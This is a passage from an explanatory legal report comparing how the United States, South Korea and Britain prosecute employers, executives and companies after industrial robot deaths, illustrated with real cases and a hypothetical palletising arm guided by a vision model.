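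If the AI LEAD Act passed, it could weaken the protection that Ford and Ventra had. A company that uses an AI system is a "deployer" under the bill. A deployer would normally be liable only if it substantially modified the system or intentionally misused it, but it could also be held liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach. In the palletising example, the deployer is the warehouse company, which is also the technician's employer. The provisions on deployers do not mention workers' compensation, so if the developer went bankrupt, a court would probably have to decide whether the family could bring a federal product liability claim against the employer even though state law bars them from suing it.

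## A robot death in Alabama: prosecuting an employer in the United States

Eleven months after Wanda Holbrook died in Michigan, a robot killed Regina Elsea, a 20-year-old machine operator at a car-parts plant in Cusseta, Alabama. Holbrook's employer paid a $7,000 civil fine, but Elsea's employer, Ajin USA, pleaded guilty to a federal crime, largely because of what its supervisors had let people do in the 15 minutes before the accident.

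### The stopped line

On 18 June 2016, two weeks before Elsea's wedding, an assembly line at Ajin stopped. She and three co-workers went into a robotic station to clear a sensor fault, and the robot restarted abruptly and crushed her, according to the U.S. Department of Labor (2016).

Nobody in the cell had locked off the power. Federal rules require a procedure for this, called lockout/tagout, and Ajin had written one. But the company had known for at least two years that its supervisors did not effectively enforce it, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Auto-Parts Manufacturing Company Sentenced in Worker Death Case*. In the 15 minutes before Elsea's injury, workers entered cells without locking out at least five times while their supervisors were present, and nobody stopped or reprimanded them. Supervisors also twice entered cells without locking out.

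Prosecutors did not need to explain why the robot restarted. A sensor, a colleague at a control panel or a fault in its program can restart a machine, and a lock on the power supply protects against all of these. The case against Ajin would have been the same if its robot had used a learned controller.

### Citations, plea and sentence

The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department's safety regulator, cited Ajin in December 2016 for 23 violations. It classed 19 of them as wilful and "egregious", meaning that it proposed a separate fine for each instance instead of grouping them. It also cited two staffing agencies that supplied temporary workers to the plant. The proposed fines for the three companies totalled more than $2.5 million, according to Safety News Alert.

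Ajin contested the citations, and the civil case outlasted the criminal one. In March 2023, almost seven years after the death, the U.S. Department of Labor (2023) announced that the independent commission that hears such disputes had affirmed the citations, with $1.3 million in penalties. In that announcement, the department counted 51 violations, 48 of them wilful. It is not clear why the numbers had changed.

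The court sentenced Ajin on 9 November 2020, according to OSHA's *Auto Parts Manufacturer Agrees to Implement Aggressive Safety and Health Policies* (2020). The company had pleaded guilty to one charge, a misdemeanor according to the Associated Press. The court fined it $500,000 and ordered it to pay $1 million in restitution to Elsea's estate. It also put the company on probation for three years, with weekly lockout inspections, an anonymous channel for safety complaints and an outside auditor to oversee the safety plan.

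The restitution was eight times what Holbrook's widower received in his workers' compensation settlement. Restitution is part of a criminal sentence, so the workers' compensation bar on suing an employer does not block it. For an American family that cannot sue, a prosecution may be the only way to get a large sum from the employer.

### The elements of the offence

Section 17(e) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 makes it a crime for an employer to wilfully violate a safety standard if the violation causes an employee's death.

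The defendant must be an employer, which usually means the company rather than a supervisor. In *United States v. Doig* (1991), a federal appeals court held that prosecutors could not charge the manager of a tunnel project with aiding his company's crime, because Congress had aimed the offence at employers. An owner or senior officer who effectively runs the business can sometimes count as an employer. In *United States v. Pitt-Des Moines* (1999), the same court upheld a conviction over the death of another company's worker on a shared building site. That ruling might conceivably cover an integrator whose own staff were operating the palletising arm, but almost certainly not a developer that trained the model and had nobody in the warehouse.

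The employer must also have broken a specific standard, rule or order. Ajin broke the lockout standard. OSHA has no standard written for robots, so prosecutors rely on general ones about hazardous energy and machine guards.

Wilfulness means intentional disregard of the standard or plain indifference to it. The prosecutor does not have to show that the employer wanted or expected anyone to be hurt. The proof against Ajin was that it had knowingly failed to enforce the standard for two years.

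Finally, the breach must have caused the death. This was easy to show in Elsea's case, because a robot with its power locked off could not have restarted.

The maximum prison term is six months, or a year for a second conviction. The Act sets a maximum fine of $10,000 for a first offence, but general federal sentencing law raises this to $250,000 for a person and $500,000 for a company when a misdemeanor causes a death. Ajin therefore paid the maximum. Other companies have paid less. ABC Polymer, another Alabama manufacturer, was fined $167,928 and paid $242,928 in restitution after unguarded rollers pulled in and killed a worker in 2017, according to the U.S. Department of Justice.

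Prosecutions are rare. The AFL-CIO, the main American union federation, has counted well under 200 since 1970, or two to three a year, while more than 5,000 American workers died of injuries in 2024 alone. The comparison is a little unfair, because many of those deaths were road crashes or assaults that no safety standard covers, and about half the states enforce their own safety laws. Even so, an employer is very unlikely to face this charge after a death. An executive order of May 2025 discourages criminal enforcement of federal regulations generally and favours reserving it for people who knew they were breaking the law. Ajin would probably have met that description.

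### Wilfulness and the palletising example

The employer in the palletising example may well have broken the lockout standard, because the arm still had power when the technician went in. Under the standard, a control circuit such as the arm's automatic stop does not count as a device that isolates energy. The employer would rely on the exception for minor servicing during production, which applies if the task is routine, repetitive and integral to production and the employer provides other effective protection. OSHA would reply that a system that misses one person in 1,000 is not effective protection, and I think OSHA has the stronger argument.

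That could support a civil citation, but the crime requires wilfulness. In *United States v. Ladish Malting* (1998), a worker had died when a fire escape gave way, and the trial judge told the jury that it could convict if the company should have known of the danger. The appeals court set the conviction aside because wilfulness requires actual knowledge. The warehouse company followed the integrator's manual and believed that the automatic stop made entry safe, so if it broke the standard, it did so by mistake. A careful employer might have questioned the manual, but failing to do so is negligence, which is not enough for this offence.

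Near misses could change the result. If technicians come within the arm's reach 20 times a day for 60 working days, the model has to recognise a person 1,200 times. The chance that it does so every time, calculated as for the integrator's 500 test runs, is 0.999 to the power of 1,200, or about 30%. So the model probably missed somebody at least once during the three quiet months, perhaps when the arm was moving the other way and no one noticed. If a technician had noticed a miss and reported it, and the supervisor had told everyone to carry on because locking out would slow the line, the employer's case would begin to resemble Ajin's.

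The prosecutor would have to prove that the employer knew it was leaving people exposed to a powered machine in breach of the standard. Any earlier near miss would help to show this, whether or not it involved someone crouching. Knowledge of a failure rate is also more damaging under section 17(e) than in a Michigan lawsuit, because the prosecutor does not have to show, as the family must in Michigan, that the employer knew an injury was certain.

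But prosecutors must show that somebody at the company knew. A record of the miss in a log that nobody opened would probably not be enough, unless managers suspected what was in the log and deliberately avoided looking. Prosecutors can use this doctrine, called wilful blindness, in many federal cases, but it does not cover a manager who never thought to check.

### Recognized hazards

When no specific standard applies, OSHA can use the general duty clause, section 5(a)(1) of the Act, which requires employers to keep the workplace free from "recognized hazards" that are causing or likely to cause death or serious physical harm to their employees. OSHA must show that the hazard existed, that the employer or its industry recognized it, that it was likely to cause death or serious harm, and that a feasible measure would have removed or materially reduced it.

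The most useful precedent for machines that learn is a case about a trained animal, *SeaWorld of Florida v. Perez* (2014). In 2010 a killer whale at SeaWorld in Orlando pulled its trainer, Dawn Brancheau, into the water and killed her. OSHA cited SeaWorld, which argued that its training of whales and staff had made close contact safe. A federal appeals court upheld the citation by two votes to one. SeaWorld's incident reports, and the special precautions it took with this whale, showed that it recognized the hazard. OSHA did not have to prove that anyone could have predicted this attack. As a remedy, it proposed physical barriers or a minimum distance between whales and trainers.

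The dissenting judge, Brett Kavanaugh, thought that the Labor Department should not regulate risks intrinsic to a show or a sport. In July 2025 OSHA proposed a rule along those lines for inherently risky professional activities such as performing and athletics, but it is unlikely to cover stacking cartons.

Under SeaWorld's reasoning, the risk that an arm relying on a camera to avoid people may strike one is already a recognized hazard, and the developer's error rate and the published figures for other detectors are evidence of it. The more specific risk that the model mistakes crouching people for cartons would become recognized later, perhaps after a first accident, a warning from the manufacturer or a series of industry reports. An employer could also make it a recognized hazard by recording it in its own risk assessment.

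In *Pelron* (1986), the commission that hears OSHA disputes held that the agency must define a hazard in a way that tells the employer what to do and refers to conditions the employer can control. A description as broad as "AI is unpredictable" would fail that test, but "staff work within reach of a powered arm whose only safeguard is a vision model" should pass, and it points to the remedy, a fence or a light curtain.

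A breach of the general duty clause can lead to a civil penalty of up to $165,514 for a wilful violation, the maximum set in January 2025. It cannot support the criminal charge, because section 17(e) covers only standards, rules, orders and regulations, and the clause is none of these. If a new kind of machine causes a death in a way that no existing standard covers, the employer therefore commits no crime under section 17(e), even if it knew the danger well. OSHA writes standards slowly, so the newest machines are likely to be the least covered.

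### Manslaughter under state law

State prosecutors can fill some of that gap. They can charge manslaughter without proving breach of an OSHA standard, and the defendant can be a supervisor or a developer as well as an employer. They normally have to prove recklessness, which means that the defendant knew of a serious risk and ignored it. Some states also have a lesser offence of criminally negligent homicide, which covers a gross failure to notice such a risk. State courts have generally held that the federal Act does not prevent these charges.

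Proving that the death was foreseeable can still be difficult, as New York's highest court showed in *People v. Warner-Lambert* (1980). Dust exploded in a chewing-gum factory in Queens and killed six workers. The company's insurer had warned it months earlier that the dust could explode. A grand jury indicted the company and several of its managers. Experts suggested several possible causes, including a spark from a broken machine part, but nobody was sure what set the dust off. The court dismissed the charges because the evidence did not show that the defendants could have foreseen what triggered the explosion.

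In the palletising example, the developer's known error rate is like the dust, and the label "carton" is like the spark. A defence lawyer in New York would argue that knowing a model sometimes misses people is like knowing that dust sometimes explodes, so the prosecutor must show that somebody could have foreseen this particular trigger. The prosecutor could answer that the trigger was the model's failure to detect a person, and that the technician's posture only explains why it failed. Both readings are plausible. The ruling helps defendants most when experts cannot agree on why the model failed.

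### The Senate proposal on AI agents

In September 2026, Hawley promoted the AI Agent Accountability Act, his bill with Chris Murphy, a Democrat, according to LaCasse in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*. The bill would impose civil and criminal liability on the makers and users of advanced AI, but it concerns hacking and would amend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers.

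The mental element differs between developers and operators. 葉 (2026) reports in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊* that a developer would be liable if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place and knew, or should have known, that its agent was capable of hacking. For operators, 葉's summary mixes knowledge with recklessness, and it is unclear which the bill would require. Roll Call says the bill targets reckless design by AI companies and reckless deployment by users. Recklessness is harder to prove than "should have known", so the difference matters a good deal to developers. Federal and state attorneys general could both prosecute, and Murphy said that executives might go to prison.

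Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told a Senate hearing that existing hacking laws may be hard to apply because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. He proposed strict liability for developers and deployers when a cyber incident involving AI leads to serious injury or death. His proposal goes further than the senators' bill.

Neither proposal would cover Elsea's death or the technician's, because neither death involved hacking. The proposals could apply if an AI agent broke into a factory's network and disabled a robot's safety stop. Such an attack is plausible, since one witness at the hearing described an AI model that had guided attackers into a water facility's control network.

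The developer's test would be much harsher than section 17(e) if Congress ever applied it to physical harm. The palletising model's developer could hardly deny knowing that the model sometimes failed to detect people, so the outcome of the trial would depend on whether the developer's safeguards were reasonable.

Reports differ on whether the senators had introduced the bill. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*, wrote on 1 October that they had, while LaCasse wrote a day later that they planned to. Hawley's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, says only that they "announced" it. There is no sign that the Senate had acted on it by early December 2026.

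## Robot deaths in South Korea and the law that punishes chief executives

Liability for the federal crime that Ajin admitted in Alabama normally rests with the company. In South Korea, a chief executive can go to prison for a worker's death if it resulted from the company's failure to run a proper system for finding and controlling hazards.

Robots also kill more workers in South Korea than in the United States, relative to population. Of the 355 people injured or killed by industrial robots in South Korea from 2011 to 2020, 29 died, according to official figures in Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident*. That is about three deaths a year, compared with fewer than two in Layne's count for the United States, which has more than six times as many people.

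Two later deaths happened in the same rural county, Goseong in South Gyeongsang province. Both involved robots that put boxes on pallets, like the arm in the palletising example.

### The pepper-packing plant

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a technician in his forties was checking a robot's sensor at a plant that packs bell peppers. He worked for a company that installs industrial robots. The robot's arm gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt, crushing his face and chest, and he died of his injuries.

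The police changed their explanation of the accident a day after the first reports, which had made it sound almost exactly like the palletising example. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot*, relaying a news agency's account of what the police had said, reported that the robot had apparently malfunctioned and identified the man as a box. The later explanation appeared in CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), where the head of investigations at the local police station described "a machine that simply picks up boxes and puts them on pallets", with no advanced AI. Another officer said that security footage showed the man near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the robot, and that this was clearly not a case of a robot confusing a human with a box.

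On the second account, the sensor correctly detected a box and the arm followed its program. No part of the machine was designed to tell people from boxes. The death is therefore a poor example of a mistake by a learned controller, although the early headlines can still lead people to use it as one.

Kim reports in *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* that the police at that stage thought human error was more likely than a problem with the machine. But someone testing a box sensor may well hold a box in front of it, and both the installer and the plant could have expected that. A fuller investigation would examine why the arm had power while the worker stood within its reach, and who decided that it should.

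It is unclear whether anyone asked. The Korean and English press do not seem to have reported any charge, verdict or official finding on the cause since. The law on chief executives may not have applied, because it exempted businesses with fewer than 50 staff until January 2024.

### The Ottogi SF plant

According to the company's public disclosure about the September 2026 death, summarised in NewsTomato's *오뚜기SF 공장서 도급업체 노동자 끼임 사고…나흘만에 숨져* (2026), two workers had gone inside the palletising machine to look into a fault. One came out, believed that the other had left too, and pressed the reset button. The machine restarted, and its arm crushed the second man's upper body against a pallet. He had surgery for a spinal fracture, developed sepsis and kidney failure, and died on 25 September. 설 gives a slightly different account, in which the man was tidying a pallet inside the machine.

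최 (2026), in *오뚜기 계열사 끼임사고..안전조치 미흡 정황*, reported that by the end of the month the labour ministry had found that nobody had locked or tagged the controls. The ministry had also found that the man's normal job was driving a forklift, not maintaining robots. If each man had hung his own lock on the power supply, the colleague's mistaken belief would have done no harm, because the second man's lock would still have been there.

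On the day he died, the ministry ordered work at the site to stop. Investigators were looking into why a forklift driver was checking a robot and whether the plant had posted a supervisor. No charges had been reported by early December 2026, but charging decisions can take years. Prosecutors took until January 2025 to decide on charges over an April 2022 pallet-machine death at Maeil Dairies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Maeil Dairies Cleared of Serious Accident Charges*.

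### Duties and penalties under the Act

Prosecutors in the Ottogi SF case can use the *Serious Accidents Punishment Act* (2021), which can apply after a single death at work. It took effect in January 2022 for larger businesses and two years later for smaller ones, and it still exempts those with fewer than five staff.

The Act's main duties fall on the business owner and the "responsible managing officer", defined as the person who represents the business and has overall authority over it, or someone who takes charge of safety "in a corresponding manner". Companies hoped the second part of this definition would let them appoint a safety chief to stand trial in the chief executive's place. For several years, this approach failed. A study of 53 lower-court judgments up to July 2025, *중대재해처벌법상 ‘경영책임자등’의 범위에 관한 판례 분석* (2026), found that courts treated the chief executive as the responsible officer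 and had never accepted an independent safety chief instead.

That changed in December 2025, when a court in Yeoju acquitted a chief executive because the safety chief was the responsible officer. Shin & Kim's *중대재해처벌법 위반사건에서 대표이사가 아닌 안전보건최고책임자(CSO)를 경영책임자로 보아 대표이사에게 무죄를 선고한 첫 판결* (2026) describes it as the first such ruling. In another case, prosecutors charged the chairman of a business group after three workers died in a collapse at a quarry run by a company the group owned. According to Shin & Kim's *대표이사가 아닌 계열사 총괄회장은 특수한 경우가 아닌 이상, 중대재해처벌법상 경영책임자에 해당하지 않는다는* (2026), the court held that someone other than the chief executive counts as the responsible officer only if that person ran the business so directly that the chief executive could not, or could hardly, carry out the duties. It was not enough that the chairman had received reports and sometimes given instructions.

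The responsible officer must set up and run a safety management system with enough staff and money, prevent accidents from recurring, obey government orders to correct hazards, and ensure the company can meet its duties under other safety laws. A presidential decree details these duties. Among other things, the company must have a procedure for identifying and reducing the hazards of its particular business, and must check at least every six months that the procedure is working. Australian law gives company officers a comparable duty of due diligence.

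If a breach of these duties results in a death, the officer faces at least a year in prison, a fine of up to 1 billion won (roughly $700,000), or both. The company faces a separate fine of up to 5 billion won unless it took due care to supervise its business. The penalties under Section 17(e) of the American Act are far lighter.

South Korea has no equivalent of the American compensation bar, so a dead worker's relatives can sue the employer for losses that the state insurance does not cover. If the breach was intentional or grossly negligent, the Act allows a court to award up to five times the loss. Judges must consider, among other things, how much the company gained from the breach and how hard it tried to put things right.

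### Why prosecutors need not prove a prediction

The chief executive of a large manufacturer cannot know the state of every machine. Under ordinary negligence law, that ignorance helps the defence, because a person who has never heard of a worn part can hardly have foreseen that it would break. The Act makes the failure to find out an offence if someone dies as a result. In *2025도15060* (2026), the Supreme Court (대법원) described the Act's purpose as preventing accidents that arise from a company's culture or an inadequate safety management system.

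The first chief executive to go to prison under the Act ran a steel plant in Haman. In March 2022 an old fabric belt snapped there, and a 1.2-tonne plate fell from a crane. It trapped the leg of a maintenance contractor's employee, who bled to death. Shin & Kim's *중대재해처벌법 2호 판결 (A사 경남공장 하청노동자 협착 사망사고) 도급인A사 대표이사 징역1년 실형선고(법정구속)* (2023) recounts the accident. In *2022고합95* (2023), the court (창원지방법원 마산지원) sentenced the chief executive to one year in prison and fined the company 100 million won, roughly $70,000. He had no criteria for judging whether his safety managers were doing their jobs or whether contractors could work safely. To convict him under the Act, prosecutors did not have to prove that he knew anything about the belt.

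Prosecutors did have to prove that the breach led to the death. Courts have generally required proof that the failure at the top allowed a failure on site, such as the use of a worn belt, and that the failure on site killed the worker. A prosecution can fail at either link. After a freight wagon killed a railway worker, the labour ministry accused the head of a public body of having no proper plan to prevent repeat accidents. The body's lawyers argued that it had met its safety duties and that nobody could connect a missing plan to this death, and prosecutors dropped the case. This account comes from those lawyers, in 화우's *중대재해형사사건에서 A공공기관을변호하여불기소처분도출* (2024).

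Foreseeability can also become an issue again at this stage, as it did in the Maeil Dairies case. A worker in his thirties had gone through a narrow opening meant for pallets to reach the machine that supplies them. Prosecutors called this an abnormal route, accepted that the accident was exceptional and unforeseeable, and cleared the chief executive and three safety managers. Judge Jarbou reasoned almost the opposite way in Michigan, treating the wall that Wanda Holbrook climbed as evidence that its builder had expected people to cross. Her approach seems more convincing. A person can often fit through an opening made for pallets, and engineers who design machine guards routinely treat such openings as ways in. But the Maeil decision shows that the Act has not ended the argument over how specifically to describe the harm, and prosecutors can settle it without a trial.

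### The palletising example under Korean law

South Korea's safety regulations, unlike OSHA's, have rules specifically for robots. An employer must put a fence at least 1.8 metres high around a robot that could injure someone, or a light curtain or similar device where a conveyor leaves no room for a fence. The labour ministry can waive this requirement for a robot it accepts as meeting recognised safety standards. The warehouse in the example has no fence, so without a waiver, prosecutors could rely on that breach and would hardly need to mention the vision model.

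With a waiver, the case against the warehouse's chief executive would depend on the company's procedure for finding hazards. Suppose the company adopted the integrator's manual and never asked what would happen if the camera missed someone. At the developer's rate of one miss in 1,000 and 20 approaches a day, the model would miss somebody about once every 50 working days. Anyone who had asked for the developer's rate could have calculated this without imagining a crouching technician. A court could fairly conclude that a procedure that worked would have led to a fence, a light curtain or a rule about switching off the power, and that any of these would have saved the technician.

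The chief executive would have a much better defence if the developer had honestly reported a rate of one in 10 million. The same calculation then gives one miss in 500,000 working days, or about 2,000 years. A careful company might do the calculation and keep the procedure, and a technician might still be killed because the developer's test pictures contained no crouching people. Its chief executive would have run the kind of system that the Act requires. To convict, the court would have to find that a competent assessor would have asked what was in the test pictures. That might have been too much to expect in 2022, but by late 2026 it looks like a fairly basic question, after experiments like those of Zhang and colleagues.

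Records of near misses also matter more in South Korea than under section 17(e), because a log that nobody opened would itself help to prove that the company's procedure for finding hazards did not work.

### If the victim works for the installer

The technician who died at the pepper plant worked for the installer. If the same were true in the palletising example, two chief executives could be liable. Under the Act, a company that brings in a contractor owes the contractor's workers the same duties as its own wherever it is "actually responsible for controlling, operating, and managing" the equipment or the place. The integrator's chief executive also owes duties to the integrator's staff in any workplace the integrator controls.

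Control may depend on whether the plant has taken delivery of the equipment. In *2024도5902* (2026), the Supreme Court (대법원) considered the case of a power company that had ordered pollution-control equipment for a new power station. In April 2020 workers were testing a transformer that the contractor had not yet handed over. Their test probe did not fit the terminals on the low-voltage side, so they moved to the 11,000-volt side, where an electrical explosion killed one of the contractor's employees. The court held that the power company lacked real control over the hazard. It had approved work permits and chaired weekly meetings, but the contractor had the expertise and the contractual duty to carry out the tests. The court overturned the power company's conviction, sent that part of the case back to be decided again, and upheld the convictions of the contractor and a subcontractor.

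That case came under an older safety statute with special rules for construction clients, so it does not settle how courts will read the newer Act. But it suggests that a warehouse operator would be less likely to be prosecuted if an installer's technician died while commissioning the arm than if the technician died on a service visit a year later. The judges also reasoned that if every check by a client counted as control, clients would stop checking and sites would become more dangerous.

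The manufacturer and the developer would largely escape the Act. Its separate chapter on defective products can punish a manufacturer's chief executive when a badly designed product kills a member of the public, but it excludes any death that counts as an industrial accident. The chief executive could face at least a year in prison if a design defect caused the arm to kill a visitor on a tour of the warehouse, but the chapter would not apply if the arm killed a technician in the same spot. A developer that supplied only the model might not be covered even if a visitor died, because the Act defines a product as movable property, and trained weights do not obviously fit that definition.

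### Convictions and sentences

In January 2026 the Supreme Court rejected a common defence. A company had argued that the Act did not cover a fatal accident at one of its factories because fewer than 50 people worked there. In the ruling that also described the Act's purpose, the court held that judges should add up the staff at all the sites a company runs as a single business. A logistics firm with dozens of small warehouses therefore cannot count each one separately. The rule still matters now that the threshold is five, although few firms large enough to buy a palletising robot are likely to have fewer than five staff.

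Most of those convicted stay out of prison. The labour ministry (고용노동부) release *2025년 하반기 중대산업재해 발생 사실 공표* (2026) covers 22 workplaces whose convictions became final in the second half of 2025. One responsible officer went to prison, 22 received suspended prison terms, and one received a suspended term and a fine. The minimum prison term is one year, but Korean judges can suspend terms of up to three years.

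The list leaves out acquittals. The National Assembly's research service put them at roughly one in ten first-instance judgments in mid-2025, about three times the rate for criminal cases generally. Acquittals do not always depend on the quality of the safety system. In 대구지방법원 영덕지원's *2023고단226* (2024), the court acquitted a small builder and its chief executive of the charge under the Act, while the site manager received a suspended sentence under other laws. The original contract was worth 4.2 billion won, below the 5 billion at which the Act first applied to construction work, which may well explain the acquittal.

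The heaviest sentence so far was the 15 years a trial court gave the chief executive of Aricell after a fire at its battery factory killed 23 people in June 2024. An appeal court cut this to four years in April 2026 (Kang, 2026, *S. Korea*). The appeal judges held that the regulations required emergency exits in buildings that handle hazardous materials but not on every floor, so the lack of an exit on a particular floor was not a breach. They also gave weight to the company's settlements with the families. The trial judge had warned of a vicious cycle in which companies pay compensation, receive lighter sentences and have less reason to prevent the next accident. Bereaved families urged prosecutors to appeal.

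The reasoning about exits could matter for a machine that learns. Korean regulations on fences and start switches are detailed, but no comparable rule specifies how an employer must test a vision model or what its training pictures must contain. If judges find a failure on site only where a detailed rule required a specific measure, a chief executive could run a poor system for assessing AI and still avoid conviction, because the second link in the chain of causation would be missing.

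### Deaths since 2022

The labour ministry investigates fatal accidents in which an employer may have broken safety law. Its annual counts are a rough test of whether the Act has saved lives. Larger sites are those with at least 50 staff or, in construction, a contract worth at least 5 billion won.

| Year | Deaths at larger sites | Deaths at smaller sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 248 | 435 | 683 |
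| 2022 | 256 | 388 | 644 |
| 2023 | 244 | 354 | 598 |
| 2024 | 250 | 339 | 589 |

Total deaths fell by 14% in three years, but deaths at larger sites, where the Act applied from January 2022, barely changed. The whole fall came at smaller sites, and most of it came before the Act applied to them in January 2024.

This weakens the case that the Act reduced deaths, but it does not prove that the Act failed. Deaths at larger sites might have risen without it, and small firms may have started preparing early. Construction, the most dangerous large industry, also slowed during these years, which would reduce deaths under any law. A single disaster can also hide a trend. The Aricell fire accounts for 23 of the 589 deaths in 2024.

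The original exemption covered sites with fewer than 50 staff. These sites employed 76% of the 9,380 workers who died in accidents from 2013 to 2022, according to 민주노총's *중대재해처벌법 50인(억)미만 사업장 적용유예 연장 반대 의견서* (2023), a union confederation's paper against extending the exemption.

The confederation's research institute (민주노동연구원, 2025) measured success differently, by surveying safety staff from both unions and management about whether companies had built safety systems and were using them day to day. This is reasonable to study, since the Act borrows the British idea that companies should manage their own risks, but a company can have an active safety department without having fewer deaths.

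Workplace deaths in the first quarter of 2026 were 17.5% lower than a year earlier and fatal falls halved, although a factory fire in Daejeon pushed up deaths in manufacturing, according to Asia Business Daily's *Did the 'War on Industrial Accidents' Work?* (2026). By then a new government had made workplace deaths one of its main priorities, so the Act is at most part of the explanation. These totals are of little use for judging the law's effect on robot deaths, because robots kill only about three workers a year. Preventing all of those deaths would have lowered the national count by less than 1%.

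## Britain's corporate manslaughter and workplace safety Acts

In April 2017 a robot arm on a packing line crushed Andrew Tibbott, a 48-year-old employee of Deco-Pak, a company near Halifax in Yorkshire that bags decorative stone. The prosecution argued that staff worked inside the robot's enclosure with its safety systems bypassed. A jury convicted the company of corporate manslaughter, and in 2022 the judge fined it £700,000.

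South Korean prosecutors could have asked for the chief executive of such a company to go to prison. Britain's corporate manslaughter offence applies only to organisations, and the main penalty is a fine. A British director can still go to prison after a worker's death under other laws, but only if prosecutors prove something about that director's own conduct. British prosecutors far more often use an older statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974, which does not require a death.

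### The two Acts compared

Under the *Corporate Manslaughter and Corporate Homicide Act 2007*, an organisation is guilty if the way it manages or organises its activities causes a death and amounts to a gross breach of a duty of care it owed to the victim. A breach is gross if the conduct "falls far below what can reasonably be expected" of the organisation. The way senior managers ran its activities must also have been a substantial element in the breach. Senior managers are those who play significant roles in running all or a substantial part of the organisation, or in deciding how to run it.

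Parliament wanted to make large companies easier to convict. According to the Act's *Explanatory Notes*, prosecutors previously had to show that a "directing mind", one senior person who embodied the company, was also guilty of manslaughter. This rule helped defeat the prosecution of P&O European Ferries over the 1987 Zeebrugge ferry capsize, which killed 193 people. Jurors can now add up the failings of several senior managers, even if none of them is guilty alone.

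Section 2 of the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974 requires employers to ensure the safety of their employees so far as is reasonably practicable. Section 3 creates a similar duty towards others whom the business may put at risk, such as contractors and visitors. Under section 40, the defendant must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more.

| | 2007 Act | 1974 Act, sections 2 and 3 |
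|---|---|---|
| What the prosecutor proves | A gross breach of duty that caused a death, with senior management playing a substantial part | A real risk to people's safety from the way the business operated |
| Need for a death | Yes | No |
| Proof about precautions | The prosecutor proves that they fell far short | The defendant proves that it did all that was reasonably practicable |
| Directors and managers | Not liable under this Act | Liable if the offence resulted from their consent, connivance or neglect |
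| Maximum penalty | Unlimited fine | Unlimited fine, and two years in prison for an individual |
| Top of the sentencing range for a large company | £20 million | £10 million |

Courts have convicted only a few dozen organisations of corporate manslaughter since the Act took effect in April 2008. Most were small firms where the decision-makers were closely involved in the work. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the main safety regulator, completes roughly 250 prosecutions a year under the 1974 Act and related regulations, and more than nine in ten end in a conviction.

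Corporate manslaughter is much harder to prove than an offence under the 1974 Act. In July 2015 an explosion at a wood mill in Bosley, Cheshire, killed four people. The trial judge stopped the manslaughter case because the evidence could not rule out causes other than gross negligence, and the Court of Appeal upheld that decision in *R v Wood Treatment Ltd* (2021). The company then admitted an offence under the 1974 Act and was fined £75,000. Like the New York court that considered the exploding chewing-gum factory, the British judges would not let a jury guess at the cause. A prosecutor in the palletising example could probably avoid this difficulty by proving that a fence would have kept the arm away from the technician, which does not require explaining the label "carton".

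### Gross disproportion

The usual definition of "reasonably practicable" comes from *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949). The side of an underground road in a Welsh colliery gave way and killed a miner. An inspection would not have revealed the flaw in the rock that caused the collapse. The Board argued that it could not be expected to shore up every road in its mines. Lord Justice Asquith held that the law required weighing the risk against the money, time and trouble of preventing it. A defendant had to show that this burden was grossly disproportionate to the risk. The Board had not made that comparison, and the miner's widow won.

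The flaw in the rock was about as hard to see as an error in a model's weights. The Board was still liable because it could have supported the road without knowing where the flaw was.

In an example with invented figures, technicians come within reach of the palletising arm 5,000 times a year, or 50,000 times in ten years. If the model fails to detect someone once in every 1,000 approaches, it does so 50 times. If one in 500 of those failures is fatal, the expected number of deaths is 0.1. British officials value preventing a death at roughly £2 million, so the risk is valued at £200,000. A light curtain that costs £60,000 over the ten years, including lost production, is worth having even without the law's bias towards safety.

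If the model misses only one person in 10 million, the same calculation values the risk at £20. The light curtain then costs 3,000 times as much as the harm it prevents, and the employer has a real defence. That defence depends on whether the miss rate holds for everyone who will approach the arm, including people who crouch. HSE also expects companies to follow established good practice, and does not normally accept a cost calculation as a reason for doing less.

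### Proving a risk

Shaun Riley died in January 2003 when the dumper truck he was driving tipped over, and nobody saw how it happened. The defendants complained that prosecutors had never identified exactly what they had done wrong, but in *R v Chargot* (2008) the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that prosecutors did not have to. Solicitors Journal's *Sweet tangerine* (2011) explains that prosecutors must prove only that the employer did not achieve people's safety, the result described in sections 2 and 3. The employer must then prove that it took all reasonably practicable precautions.

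The prosecutor must still give the defendant fair notice of the case, according to LCCSA's *R v Chargot Ltd* (2008), a summary published by an association of London solicitors. If nobody was hurt, the prosecutor may also need more evidence that there was a risk. The risk must be material, which CMS's *R v Chargot*, a law firm's commentary, describes as one that "a reasonable person would appreciate and take steps to guard against". Sections 2 and 3 of the Act do not mention foreseeability, but that phrase brought it back in, and defence lawyers soon relied on it.

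A machine for making jelly beans trapped and killed an employee at Tangerine Confectionery's factory in Poole in 2008. The company was fined £300,000 and appealed, arguing that prosecutors should have had to prove that the accident was foreseeable. The Court of Appeal dismissed the appeal in 2011, along with one by the waste company Veolia, and held that employers must look beyond obvious risks, as New Law Journal's *Risky business* (2011) reported. Foreseeability helps a jury decide whether the work posed a material risk of that kind of injury, but prosecutors need not prove that anyone could have predicted the particular accident. Tangerine could therefore be liable even though nobody could explain why the employee had gone into the machine while it had power, because there was a risk that people might do so.

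So the 1974 Act largely settles the argument about how specifically to describe the harm in the prosecutor's favour. In the palletising example, a prosecutor would describe the risk as "the arm may strike somebody whom the camera misses". Even if nobody had imagined that the system could mistake a technician's back for a carton, the warehouse company would be convicted unless it proved that a fence or light curtain was not reasonably practicable.

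British courts also give little weight to a worker's own mistake when judging an employer. Nestlé argued in a sentencing appeal that an injured employee's actions affected whether the harm was reasonably foreseeable. According to the barristers' chambers 2 Hare Court (2022), the judges answered that an employee's conduct will generally be irrelevant, because employers can foresee that employees will neglect their own safety. Korean prosecutors, by contrast, cleared the managers of Maeil Dairies because a worker had used an abnormal route.

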